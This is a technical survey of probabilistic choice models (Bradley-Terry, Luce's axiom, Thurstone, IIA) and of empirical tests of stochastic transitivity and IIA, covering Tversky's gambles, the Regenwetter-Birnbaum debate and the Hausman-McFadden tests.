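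On a finite set, the quadruple condition can hold even when no scores exist. With six options, suppose p(a,d) > p(b,f), p(b,e) > p(c,d) and p(c,f) > p(a,e). The score differences on each side add up to u(a) + u(b) + u(c) - u(d) - u(e) - u(f), so no scores can satisfy all three inequalities. The quadruple condition compares only two differences at a time, so it can hold despite this contradiction. One can construct such a case by starting from scores that make each of the three comparisons an exact tie, with no other ties except those that these three imply, and then shifting the tied probabilities slightly. The full test for a finite set is to write one inequality between score differences for each comparison of probabilities and check whether the system has a solution.

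Probabilities of 0 and 1 cause a separate difficulty. Anyone offered six cents or five will always take six, and will also always take a large sum over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so if probability must rise whenever the utility difference grows, the two differences must be equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd". They assume that all probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, uses a looser definition of a Fechnerian model, in which the probability must not fall as the utility difference grows but may stay level, so differences of different sizes can share the probability 1.

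### The product rule

Bradley-Terry also fixes the shape of the curve that turns score differences into probabilities. The odds of a over b are p(a,b)/p(b,a), which under the logistic formula equal exp(u(a) - u(b)). Multiplying the odds round a cycle gives

[p(a,b)/p(b,a)] × [p(b,c)/p(c,b)] × [p(c,a)/p(a,c)] = exp( u(a) - u(b) + u(b) - u(c) + u(c) - u(a) ) = exp(0) = 1.

Clearing the denominators gives the *product rule*:

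p(a,b) p(b,c) p(c,a) = p(b,a) p(c,b) p(a,c).

In terms of log-odds, with L(a,b) = log( p(a,b)/p(b,a) ), the rule is L(a,b) + L(b,c) + L(c,a) = 0.

If all probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, the rule is also sufficient for a Bradley-Terry scale to exist. Choose any option r as a reference point and give every option x the score u(x) = L(x,r), so that r itself scores 0. For any a and b, the rule applied to a, b and r says

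L(a,b) + L(b,r) + L(r,a) = 0.

Since L(r,a) = -L(a,r), this rearranges to L(a,b) = L(a,r) - L(b,r) = u(a) - u(b). This is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the log-odds equal a difference in scores. The proof assumes only that the log-odds add up to zero around cycles of three, and the formula implies that they do so around longer cycles too. Unlike the quadruple condition, the product rule needs no continuity and works for any number of options. Ten options have 45 pairwise probabilities but only nine free scores, so the rule imposes 36 independent equations.

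When some probabilities are 0 or 1, the log-odds are infinite and the proof fails. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) extends the result by adding a second utility function. The option with the higher value on this function is always chosen, and the ordinary scores determine the choice probabilities only when two options tie on it.

Suppose we draw three raters at random and give each of them a different pair from a, b and c. The left side of the product rule is the probability that their labels form the cycle a over b, b over c and c over a. The right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. Cycles can occur under Bradley-Terry, but both directions must be equally likely. *Multialternative Neural Decision Processes* (2020) similarly describes the condition as meaning that intransitive choices come only from noise.

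For the three equal groups of raters, the left side is (2/3)³ = 8/27 and the right side is (1/3)³ = 1/27. Each log-odds is log 2, about 0.69, so the three add up to 2.08 instead of zero. One direction around the cycle is eight times as likely as the other, although every rater has a transitive ranking and no one chose at random.

Fechnerian models differ in how they combine p(a,b) and p(b,c) to give p(a,c). Suppose p(a,b) = p(b,c) = 0.8. Under Bradley-Terry the odds multiply, 4 × 4 = 16, so p(a,c) = 16/17, or 0.941. Thurstone's Case V, which uses a normal curve, gives 0.954. In a third model, which Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969, an internal level of excitation fluctuates and an option becomes available when the level passes that option's threshold. This model gives p(a,c) = 1 - 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.92. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of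 Comparative Judgment*, remarks that all three fitted Dawkins's pairwise data very well.

When labels are pooled across raters, failing the product rule is weaker evidence against a shared utility than failing the quadruple condition. Suppose all raters share one utility function u but differ in reliability, and every pair goes to the same mix of raters. Each rater's probability of choosing a over b increases with u(a) - u(b), so the average over raters does too. The pooled probabilities are then Fechnerian and must satisfy the quadruple condition. But if the raters' choice probabilities follow logistic curves with different slopes, their average is not logistic, so the product rule may fail.

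### Luce's choice axiom and larger menus

All the conditions so far concern pairs. Duncan Luce's *choice axiom* of 1959 connects pairs with larger menus. Let T be the full set of options, and suppose all choice probabilities are positive. For any menu M that contains a, the axiom says

P(a, M) = P(a, T) / Σ P(b, T), summed over all b in M.

In other words, people choose from the small menu as if they had chosen from everything and we had discarded the occasions on which they took something outside M. For two options in M the sum cancels, which leaves

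P(a, M) / P(b, M) = P(a, T) / P(b, T).

The odds of choosing a over b are therefore the same whatever else is on the menu, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA. If we write w(x) for P(x, T), the axiom becomes Luce's formula, in which P(a, M) is w(a) divided by the sum of w over the menu M. The weights w are unique up to multiplication by a common constant. On menus of two, the formula is Bradley-Terry with u = log w, so Luce's axiom implies the product rule.

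Real data often include options that nobody chooses. Horan's *Extended Luce Rules* connects recent attempts to allow zero probabilities with a lesser-known theorem in Luce's book.

The product rule does not imply Luce's axiom. The standard counterexample goes back to Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book, and *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2023) gives its usual form. Commuters can drive or take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. Suppose half the commuters prefer driving, half prefer the bus, and no one cares about the colour, so bus riders pick each colour equally often.

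| Menu | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and blue bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | not offered |
| Car and red bus | 1/2 | not offered | 1/2 |
| Blue bus and red bus | not offered | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three, as these commuters choose | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All three, according to Luce's formula | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Adding the red bus takes half of the blue bus's riders and none of the drivers. The odds of choosing the car over the blue bus rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. Luce's formula instead predicts that a third of the drivers would switch, and that with ten colours of bus only one commuter in eleven would still drive.

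A random utility model fits the actual choices. In this model, a quarter of the population has each of the four rankings that put the car first or last. Hess and colleagues note that constant odds are a property of the logit model, not of random utility in general. Random utility requires that adding an option does not change any person's preference between the existing options.

The problem does not show up in the pairwise probabilities. They are all one half, so the product rule holds and a Bradley-Terry model with three equal scores fits perfectly, even though half the population strongly prefers the car and half prefers the bus. Someone who fits a reward model to pairs and uses Luce's formula to predict choices among several responses relies on an assumption that cannot be tested with the pairs.

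### When the noise must be Gumbel

Adding independent Gumbel noise to fixed scores gives Luce's formula. But if people compare only pairs, choices that follow Bradley-Terry need not come from Gumbel noise. Yellott studied models that add independent, identically distributed noise to fixed scores. For pairs, only the distribution of the difference between two noise terms matters. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick had shown in 1957 that such a model agrees with Bradley-Terry on all pairs if and only if this difference follows a logistic distribution.

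Different noise distributions can give the same distribution for the difference between two noise terms, and therefore the same pairwise choices. For example, reversing the sign of Gumbel noise moves its long tail from the high end to the low end. The difference between two Gumbel terms has a logistic distribution, which is symmetric, so reversing both terms leaves pairwise choices unchanged, but it does change choices among three options. Suppose a has a Bradley-Terry weight of 2 and b and c each have a weight of 1, so that p(a,b) = 2/3. When all three are available, a is chosen with probability 1/2 under ordinary Gumbel noise and 8/15 (about 0.533) under reversed Gumbel noise. The odds of choosing a over b from the three options rise from 2 to about 2.29.

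Yellott also cites a distribution that R. G. Laha constructed in 1964. It is neither Gumbel nor reversed Gumbel, but the difference between two independent draws from it is still logistic. Yellott grants that nobody would choose it as a theory of behaviour, but it shows that no amount of pairwise data can establish that the noise is Gumbel. Normal noise is an exception, because Harald Cramér proved that if the difference of two independent noise terms is normal, each term must be normal too. Pairwise choices that follow Case V exactly therefore do identify the noise as normal.

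Yellott proved that if the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, and the model satisfies Luce's axiom on every menu drawn from three options, the noise must be Gumbel, up to shifting or stretching the distribution. He conjectured that three options would identify any other noise distribution in the same way, but later reported a counterexample.

He also gave a more intuitive reason for the Gumbel distribution. Suppose someone chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then among k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for every k. Luce's formula gives a sensible result here because every option is duplicated equally, but it does badly in the red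 bus example, where only one option is duplicated.

The noise must be independent across options. If raters' utilities for different options can be correlated, adding the same random amount to every option's utility changes no choice, so the choices can't determine the full distribution of utilities. The commuters' utilities for the two buses are correlated in this way, since anyone who values one bus highly also values the other highly.

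The table shows which conditions each model must satisfy. "No" means the model allows violations, and a dash means the model covers only pairs.

| Model | Triangle inequality | Weak transitivity | Moderate transitivity | Strong transitivity | Quadruple condition | Product rule | IIA on larger menus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General random utility model | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
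| Majorities follow one ranking | no | yes | no | no | no | no | – |
| Moderate utility | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | – |
| Simple scalability | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | – |
| Fechnerian model | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | – |
| Thurstone's Case V, any menu | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Bradley-Terry | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Luce's formula | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

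## Do people's repeated pairwise choices pass the tests?

Someone who prefers a to b and b to c should also prefer a to c. This axiom, transitivity, is hard to test because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. A person offered a and b 20 times may choose a 13 times, and the axiom doesn't cover choice frequencies. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober call this difficulty *Luce's challenge*, after Duncan Luce. A researcher has to restate the axiom as a hypothesis about choice probabilities and then test it with suitable statistics.

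### From an axiom to a testable hypothesis

Many researchers have skipped the restatement and counted cycles, in which someone chooses a over b, b over c and c over a. These counts are hard to interpret. Suppose someone prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If they choose 0 over 2, there is one cycle, but if they choose 0 over 101, there are 100, even though each case departs from a perfect ranking in only one comparison.

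Other researchers have tested whether people give cyclic answers more often than they would by tossing coins. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* objects that this test would count someone who tossed a coin for every choice as transitive. The test also becomes nearly impossible to fail as options are added. With three options, two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. With five options, 904 of the 1,024 sets contain a cycle, so a person would fail only by giving cyclic sets more than 88 per cent of the time.

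Tversky used weak stochastic transitivity, which treats whatever a person chooses most often as their preference. Regenwetter and colleagues use a mixture model, in which the person always has some ranking but the ranking may change between choices. This is the general random utility model applied to one person over time. They illustrate it with a professor who always meets her student at the closest of three places to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and her choices form the same majority cycle as those of the three equal groups of raters, although she ranks the places by distance every time.

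With up to five options, the mixture model holds exactly when all the triangle inequalities hold, so a researcher can test the model by testing them. The usual likelihood-ratio test compares the misfit with a chi-square distribution, but the theory behind that comparison does not apply on the boundary of an inequality. If the observed proportions slightly violate one inequality, the best-fitting probabilities that satisfy it lie on its boundary. When the true probabilities lie on a single flat boundary, about half of all samples fall on the permitted side and show no misfit, and the misfit follows the chi-square distribution only in the other half.

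One of Tversky's participants violated a single triangle inequality, with a misfit of 0.71. The ordinary chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom gives a p-value of 0.40, but the correct half-and-half mixture gives 0.20. Where several boundaries meet, the mixture has more components, and their weights depend on the shape of the permitted region near the estimate. In 2009, Davis-Stober published a method for calculating these weights.

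### Tversky's gambles

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) is the classic report of cyclic preferences. He used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less and had a winning probability 1/24 higher, so e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Tversky thought that some people would ignore small differences in probability and take the larger prize, but choose the better odds when the difference was large enough. He called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. Someone who follows it chooses a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a.

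*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tversky chose his participants. Eighteen students first compared the neighbouring gambles and the extreme pair, a and e, three times each. Tversky kept the eight who mostly took the larger prize between neighbours but the better odds between a and e. These eight then compared all ten pairs 20 times each over five weekly sessions, with other choices in between. After each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

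The first participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent. Tversky found statistically significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity in five of the eight participants.

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne pointed out that Tversky's test ignored the boundary problem. With a valid test, they found a significant violation for only one participant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted at least 110 later studies that still credited Tversky with demonstrating violations of transitivity or of rational choice, and fewer than ten that acknowledged the correction.

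Ranyard and colleagues have since revised the correction. Using newer methods, they found three significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity. The table shows their p-values next to the triangle-inequality results of Regenwetter and colleagues. There are 20 triangle inequalities for five options.

| Tversky's participant | p-value for weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequalities violated | p-value for the triangle inequalities |
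|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 7 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Participant 1 violated six triangle inequalities, but by so little that chance could easily explain the violations. Chance is a less likely explanation for participant 3, who chose d over e all 20 times and a over d 12 times, but a over e only 5 times, so p(a,d) + p(d,e) - p(a,e) was 1.35. Regenwetter and colleagues count participant 3 as the only significant violation, while Ranyard and colleagues also count participant 6, whose result is borderline. One or two failures out of eight is weak evidence against transitivity in people generally, since Tversky selected these eight because they seemed likely to be intransitive.

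### An experiment without selection

Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the study with 18 unscreened undergraduates. Each student saw three sets of five gambles and compared every pair within a set 20 times. The first set used Tversky's prizes, updated to 2007 dollars. In the second, all five gambles had the same expected value of $8.80. In the third, the prizes were gift certificates for things such as coffee or film rentals. The computer cycled through the sets and added unrelated gambles, which made it harder for students to remember and repeat earlier answers. Each student made 818 choices, one of which they played for real.

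| Set of gambles | Students whose proportions violated a triangle inequality | Significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky's, updated | 4 of 18 | 1 |
| Equal expected value | 8 of 18 | 1 |
| Gift certificates | 6 of 18 | 0 |

Two of the 54 tests found significant violations, which is about what a 5 per cent error rate would produce even if nobody was intransitive. But both violations came from the same student, which is less likely to be an accident.

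A test that rarely rejects anything would also give this result, so the researchers checked its power. They randomly drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that violate the triangle inequalities, simulated 20 choices per pair from each, and rejected the model in 76.6 per cent of cases. But most of those sets resembled no particular theory of choice, so the figure is weak evidence about the test's power to detect someone who is only occasionally intransitive.

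They also reanalysed older studies. Of 107 data sets that pooled many people's answers, 12 violated the triangle inequalities, four of them significantly. These results concern populations, which can satisfy the inequalities even if none of their members has a consistent ranking. Only two earlier studies had many repetitions from individuals who had not been selected for intransitivity. One found no significant violations among five people, and the other found four among twelve grey jays.

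### Birnbaum's objection

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for Tversky's claim was weak but argued that choice proportions are the wrong data for judging it. Suppose two people each compare every pair of a, b and c once in each of 100 blocks.

| Answers within one block | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the ranking a, b, c | 33 | 0 |
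| Follow the ranking c, a, b | 33 | 0 |
| Follow the ranking b, c, a | 34 | 0 |
| a over b, b over c, c over a | 0 | 66 |
| b over a, c over b, a over c | 0 | 34 |
| Proportion choosing a over b | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Proportion choosing b over c | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Proportion choosing a over c | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Person 1 is transitive in every block and person 2 in none, but their choice proportions are almost identical, and both sets satisfy the triangle inequality. Tversky's data survive only as proportions, so nobody can check which person his participants resembled.

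Regenwetter and colleagues worked with proportions because five options allow 1,024 possible sets of answers per block, far too many to estimate from 20 blocks. If a person's choices are statistically independent of one another, as though they drew a new ranking each time, the ten pairwise probabilities contain all the information. But under that assumption, even someone whose rankings are always transitive will sometimes give cyclic answers, because the three answers that form a cycle come from different draws. Birnbaum calculates that this can happen in up to (2/3)³, or 29.6 per cent, of blocks.

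His alternative is the *true-and-error model*. A person has one true set of preferences throughout a block, transitive or not, and sometimes makes a mistake in reporting them. The true preferences may differ between blocks. To estimate the error rate, the researcher asks about each pair twice in the same block. Let e be the probability of a mistake on a given pair, and let q be the probability that the person truly prefers a to b. If mistakes are independent, then

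Pr(a both times) = q(1 - e)² + (1 - q)e²,

Pr(one answer of each kind) = 2e(1 - e).

Whichever option the person truly prefers, they give different answers only if they make exactly one mistake, so q drops out of the second formula. If 18 per cent of repeated questions get different answers, e is 0.10. Once the error rates are known, the researcher can work out how often each true pattern must occur to produce the observed answers.

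Birnbaum uses an invented data set of 200 blocks to show how much this can change the conclusion. The proportions are 0.795 for a over b, 0.600 for b over c and 0.405 for a over c, which satisfy the triangle inequality with a sum of 0.99. Yet 71 of the blocks contain the same cycle, when only 55 would be expected if choices were independent. A chi-square test rejects independence (26.71, against a threshold of 13.3 at the 1 per cent level). A true-and-error model fits almost perfectly if the person truly has the cyclic preference in 66 per cent of blocks, but no version with only transitive preferences fits.

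### Are successive choices independent?

Birnbaum tested the independence assumption on data from 327 people who had each compared every pair of five gambles twice. For the first pair, 71 people changed their answer, compared with about 146 expected if the two answers were independent. Independence failed badly for all ten pairs, while the true-and-error model passed for all ten.

These failures mostly reflect differences between people, since a person's first answer helps predict their second. Among the 183 most consistent participants, 77 per cent followed the same ranking and 9 per cent followed its reverse. Birnbaum cites an estimate that only about 1 per cent of participants were truly intransitive on a set of three gambles from this study.

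To test independence within one person, he used data from the 18 students in Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment. He measured how well each student's answers agreed between each pair of the 20 repetitions. For 15 of the 18, agreement fell as the repetitions grew further apart, which suggests that their preferences drifted during the session. If distance made no difference, the probability that at least 15 students would show this pattern would be only 0.004.

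In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, answered that the data comfortably passed an established test of independence. They also criticised two tests that Birnbaum proposed in 2012, because nobody knew how often these tests would reject independence when it was true, and because the tests' results did not replicate within the same participant.

If the pairs are well mixed over the session, drift alone would not make a transitive person violate the triangle inequalities. The proportions are then averages over all the rankings the person held, and such averages still satisfy every inequality. Drift does affect the p-values, which assume independent choices. Birnbaum's main point still holds, because the two people in his table have the same proportions whatever the result of a test for independence.

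Mistakes can also make someone with a fixed, transitive ranking fail the triangle test. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) describes a person who always prefers a to b, b to c, and a to c, but errs 5 per cent of the time on each of the first two pairs and 25 per cent of the time on the last. The triangle sum is then 0.95 + 0.95 - 0.75 = 1.15, which exceeds the limit of 1. A violation therefore counts against transitivity only if such uneven error rates are implausible.

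Researchers can disagree about what the same true-and-error analysis shows. Butler and Pogrebna reported intransitive preferences in 2018, and Birnbaum reanalysed their data. In *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* (2020), Butler writes that the reanalysis generally supports the original finding. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe the reanalysis as an argument that changing preferences and errors could explain the choices.

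### Evidence that some people are intransitive

Ranyard and colleagues tested a specific account of how cycles arise, on Tversky's data and four replications with 116 participants in all. In this account, people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in odds. If two gambles are d steps apart in Tversky's list, the log-odds of taking the larger prize are

A + B × d.

For Tversky's first participant, the best estimates are A = 2.52 and B = -0.98. The predicted probability of choosing the larger prize is 0.82 for gambles one step apart, 0.64 at two steps, 0.40 at three and 0.20 at four. The predicted preference switches from the larger prize to the better odds between two and three steps, which creates cycles. These two parameters reproduce the main pattern in the participant's ten choice proportions.

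They then compared models with Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under another. For participants 1, 3 and 6, the evidence strongly favoured a version of this account that violates both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequalities. Participant 1 had passed the significance test for the triangle inequalities (p = 0.34), but a non-significant result means only that the data do not rule out the model. Across the four replications, earlier Bayesian analyses had found strong evidence against the triangle inequalities for about a quarter of participants. Participants in one replication were selected as Tversky's were, so the share in the general population may be lower.

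All these comparisons depend on which models the researchers chose. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to avoid specifying the shape of the noise. They assume that a person has an average strength of preference v(x,y) for x over y, and that each choice adds random noise with a mean of zero. These average preferences may be cyclic. The person chooses x if the resulting strength S is positive and y if it is negative, and decides faster the further S is from zero.

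Their result is that v(x,y) must be at least zero if, for every time limit t, the person chooses x within t at least as often as they choose y within t. A fast choice of x means that S is far above zero, and an equally fast choice of y means that it is equally far below. The condition therefore says that, for every s > 0,

Pr(S > s) ≥ Pr(S < -s).

Adding up both sides over all positive s gives the average of the positive part of S on the left and the average size of the negative part on the right. The left side is at least as large, so the average of S, which is v(x,y), cannot be negative.

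This method can also distinguish a cyclic preference from a changing ranking. If someone's utilities vary between choices, the average strength of preference for x over y is the average utility of x minus the average utility of y, so these average strengths cannot form a cycle. The method works only if strength and speed are linked in the same way whatever ranking the person currently holds. It could give the wrong answer for someone who decides faster in one mood than in another.

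Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied this method to two existing experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people made 20 choices per pair in a brain scanner. The response times determined the direction of preference for 57 per cent of pairs in the first experiment and 77 per cent in the second. Where the response times determined every preference around a possible cycle, the preferences were truly cyclic in an average of 19 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 14 per cent in the second. Individual rates ranged from 2 to 40 per cent in the first and from 0 to 50 per cent in the second.

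The paper calls this conclusive, but its theorem concerns exact probabilities, while the experiments provide only 12 or 20 choices for each pair in a given condition. One participant in the scanner counts as cyclic partly because they chose one gamble over another 12 times out of 20, and a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 20 tosses about a quarter of the time. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, also objected that the index of intransitivity in the original scanner study, which Kalenscher and colleagues published in 2010, was not based on a model of choice.

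### Transitive at every moment, with no fixed utility

The two sides disagree more about method than about typical participants. Birnbaum thinks that most of Regenwetter and colleagues' students had a single transitive order and made some errors, and that Tversky's cycles, if real, occurred only in a minority. A single order with errors is compatible with one fixed utility. But the triangle inequalities cannot establish that people have a single order, because they only test whether some mixture of rankings could produce the choice proportions.

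For Tversky's participants 2, 4 and 5, Ranyard and colleagues found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity but not against the triangle inequalities. If these participants' majority cycles are real, no Fechnerian model, including Bradley-Terry, fits their choices. Each of them could still have had a transitive ranking at every moment, as the professor did.

The ranking may even reverse completely. Birnbaum gives an example in which a person values each gamble by multiplying its prize by a weight that depends on its probability. A single number controls how the weight depends on the probability, and as that number falls gradually from 0.7 to 0.4, the person's ranking of the five gambles reverses. He also reports that in a study with Jeffrey Bahra, a few participants' answers followed one ranking perfectly for at least two repetitions of 20 trials, and later followed the opposite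 ranking perfectly.

Someone who held one ranking for half of an experiment and the reverse ranking for the other half would choose each gamble in half of its comparisons with any other. These proportions satisfy every triangle inequality. A Bradley-Terry model with equal scores would fit them perfectly, as with the commuters in the bus example, as if the person had been indifferent throughout. The single-latent-utility assumption can therefore fail even when all the labels come from one rater.

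## Do choices from larger menus pass the tests?

IIA and regularity both concern how adding or removing options changes choices, so testing them requires menus of more than two options. Economists have focused mostly on IIA, because their standard model of choice assumes it. If IIA fails, Luce's formula is wrong but other random utility models may still fit, whereas no random utility model can fit if regularity fails.

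### Removing an option on paper

The *multinomial logit model* is the econometric version of Luce's formula. Each option's score is a weighted sum of measured attributes, such as its price, and the analyst estimates the weights, or coefficients. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, which *Econometrica* published in 1984, proposed a test that needs choices from only one menu:

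1. Estimate the coefficients from everyone's choices on the full menu.
2. Delete an option, together with everyone who chose it, and estimate the coefficients again as if the remaining people had chosen from the smaller menu.
3. Compare the coefficients that appear in both estimates.

If IIA holds, discarding the people who chose an option has the same effect as never offering it, so the two sets of coefficients should differ only by chance.

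Let θF and θR be the estimates from the full and reduced menus, and VF and VR their estimated covariance matrices. The statistic is

T = (θR - θF)′ (VR - VF)⁻¹ (θR - θF).

With a single coefficient, T is the squared difference between the estimates divided by the difference between their variances. If the model is true, θF is the most precise estimate available in large samples, so its error must be uncorrelated with θR - θF. Otherwise, adding some multiple of that difference to θF would give a more precise estimate. The variance of θR - θF is therefore VR - VF. In large samples, T follows a chi-square distribution, normally with one degree of freedom for each coefficient compared.

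Hausman and McFadden applied the test to 1,408 American households that had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer in 1975. When they removed the households without a dryer, the coefficient on running costs nearly tripled, from -0.013 to -0.036. The test statistic was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, above the 1 per cent threshold of 16.8. When they instead removed the households with electric dryers, the coefficient became positive, which would mean that people preferred higher running costs, and the test statistic was 94.1.

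### What a rejection means

A large T shows that the fitted model is wrong, but IIA may not be the cause. Hausman and McFadden describe their test as a joint test of IIA and the choice of variables. For example, they measured costs at 1975 prices, although many households must have bought their dryers earlier.

A simplified case from the same paper shows how a missing variable can cause a rejection. There are three options and one variable, which equals 1 for a and 0 for b and c, so the model gives b and c the same score. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people choose a, 280 choose b and 220 choose c. The estimated coefficient is log(500/250) = 0.69 on the full menu and log(500/280) = 0.58 without c. The variances of the two estimates differ by 220/(280 × 500) = 0.00157, which gives T = 8.2, above the 5 per cent threshold of 3.84. Yet Luce's formula fits these choices perfectly with weights of 500, 280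 and 220, so the rejection arises only because the analyst left out whatever makes b more popular than c.

The test can also miss a real failure of IIA. If the model has a separate constant for each option and no other variables, the estimated odds are ratios of head counts. Deleting an option doesn't change those ratios, so T is always zero, even for the commuters with their red and blue buses. The test can only detect a failure of IIA that shows up in how choices vary with the measured attributes. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics, likewise concludes that any test of IIA depends critically on how the analyst sets up the model, which it says agrees with simulations in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model* (Cheng and Long, 2007).

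The textbook reason for a true failure of IIA is that some options are similar. Hausman and McFadden suspected that the two kinds of dryer were closer substitutes for each other than for having no dryer, so they fitted a *nested logit model*, which allows the random parts of the two dryers' utilities to be correlated. Its extra parameter is 1 when IIA holds, and values between 0 and 1 still give a random utility model. They estimated it at 0.36 (standard error 0.12). But the same kind of test rejected IIA even more strongly when they grouped gas dryers with having no dryer, which makes little sense as a grouping, so a rejection is poor evidence about which options are similar.

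Differing tastes can also make a population violate IIA, even if every individual satisfies it. Suppose that half the population chooses among a, b and c with Luce weights of 8, 1 and 1, and the other half with weights of 1, 1 and 8. On the full menu, a gets 45 per cent of the choices and b gets 10 per cent, so the odds of a over b are 4.5. Without c, a gets 69 per cent and the odds fall to about 2.3, because the half that mostly chose c now splits evenly between a and b. *Information matrix tests for multinomial logit models* discusses a general specification test that can be read as a test for such unobserved differences.

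### How reliable are the tests?

An earlier test by McFadden, Kenneth Train and William Tye compared likelihoods instead of coefficients. It fitted one set of coefficients to choices from the full menu and another to choices among the remaining options, then measured how much worse the first set predicted the second group of choices. Both sets came from the same people, so they were closer together than the chi-square distribution allows for, and the test rejected too rarely.

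Small and Hsiao (1985), in *Multinominal logit specification tests*, corrected this by splitting the sample at random. Fok and Paap (2019), in *New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models*, set out the procedure. The analyst estimates the full-menu coefficients separately on each half, giving θ1 and θ2, and combines them as

θ12 = √½ θ1 + (1 - √½) θ2, or about 0.71 θ1 + 0.29 θ2.

The analyst then deletes an option and estimates θR from the second half alone. The statistic is

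SH = -2 [ ℓ(θ12) - ℓ(θR) ],

where ℓ is the log-likelihood of the second half's choices among the remaining options.

The odd weights give the test statistic a chi-square distribution. Let VF and VR now be the variances of the full-menu and reduced-menu estimates from one half of the sample. If θ1 has weight w, the variance of θ12 - θR is VR + (2w² - 1)VF. The statistic has a chi-square distribution only if this variance equals VR, so w must be √½. With w = 0, both estimates come from the same people and the variance is too small, which is the fault in the earlier test.

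With this correction, a different random split can lead to a different conclusion, and the analyst must still decide which option to delete. Brooks, Fry and Harris (1995), in *The Size and Power Properties of Combining Choice Set Partition Tests*, recommend calculating every version of the McFadden, Train and Tye test and rejecting IIA if any version rejects it. That may suit a test that rejects too rarely, but Fok and Paap warn that repeated testing makes the rate of false rejections hard to control.

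A more basic problem with the Hausman-McFadden test is that its statistic can be negative, although a chi-square variable cannot. Vijverberg (2011), in *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test*, reviewed 276 studies that had used the test and found that 16.2 per cent of the reported values were negative. Most researchers had taken these values as support for IIA. They arise because the usual formula calculates VR only from the people who chose one of the remaining options. The estimated VR - VF then need not be positive, though the true difference is, and a large gap between the coefficients can produce a large negative T.

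In Vijverberg's simulations, the usual statistic fitted the chi-square distribution poorly even with 100,000 observations. A corrected version, which calculates VR from the whole sample and weights each person by the predicted probability of choosing one of the remaining options, fitted it closely. Among samples where IIA was false and the corrected version detected the violation, the usual version also detected it only about 11 per cent of the time with 1,000 observations and 21 per cent with 7,500, after adjustment for the usual version's false-rejection rate.

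Simulation studies disagree more about Small and Hsiao's test. *A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives* (Fry and Harris, 1996) found that most tests that delete options perform very poorly in small samples. Fok and Paap simulated 400 to 10,000 people choosing among four options. The Hausman-type tests had the wrong false-rejection rate even in fairly large samples, but the rate for Small and Hsiao's test was accurate. Fok and Paap's own preferred test neither deletes options nor splits the sample. Under IIA, choices among the people who chose either of two options must follow a logistic model for that pair, and the test checks whether one set of coefficients fits all the pairs. It was generally the best at detecting failures of IIA.

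### The attraction effect

Some experiments challenge random utility itself. Suppose beer a is cheap and beer b is better but more expensive. Now add a decoy that costs as much as a but tastes worse. The decoy is *asymmetrically dominated*, because a is at least as good in every respect, but b is not, since it costs more. Hardly anyone should want the decoy, and in a random utility model, adding it cannot make people more likely to choose a.

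In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto asked students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, films and television sets, each described by two attributes. Adding a decoy that was dominated by one existing option but not the other raised the dominating option's share by about nine percentage points on average, an increase known as the *attraction effect*.

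If the same population faces both menus, a real increase in a's share when the menu grows violates regularity, so differences in taste cannot explain it. But if one shop offers two beers and a shop in another town offers three, their customers may differ. Experimenters can assign people to menus at random, so that the groups differ only by chance, or give both menus to the same people.

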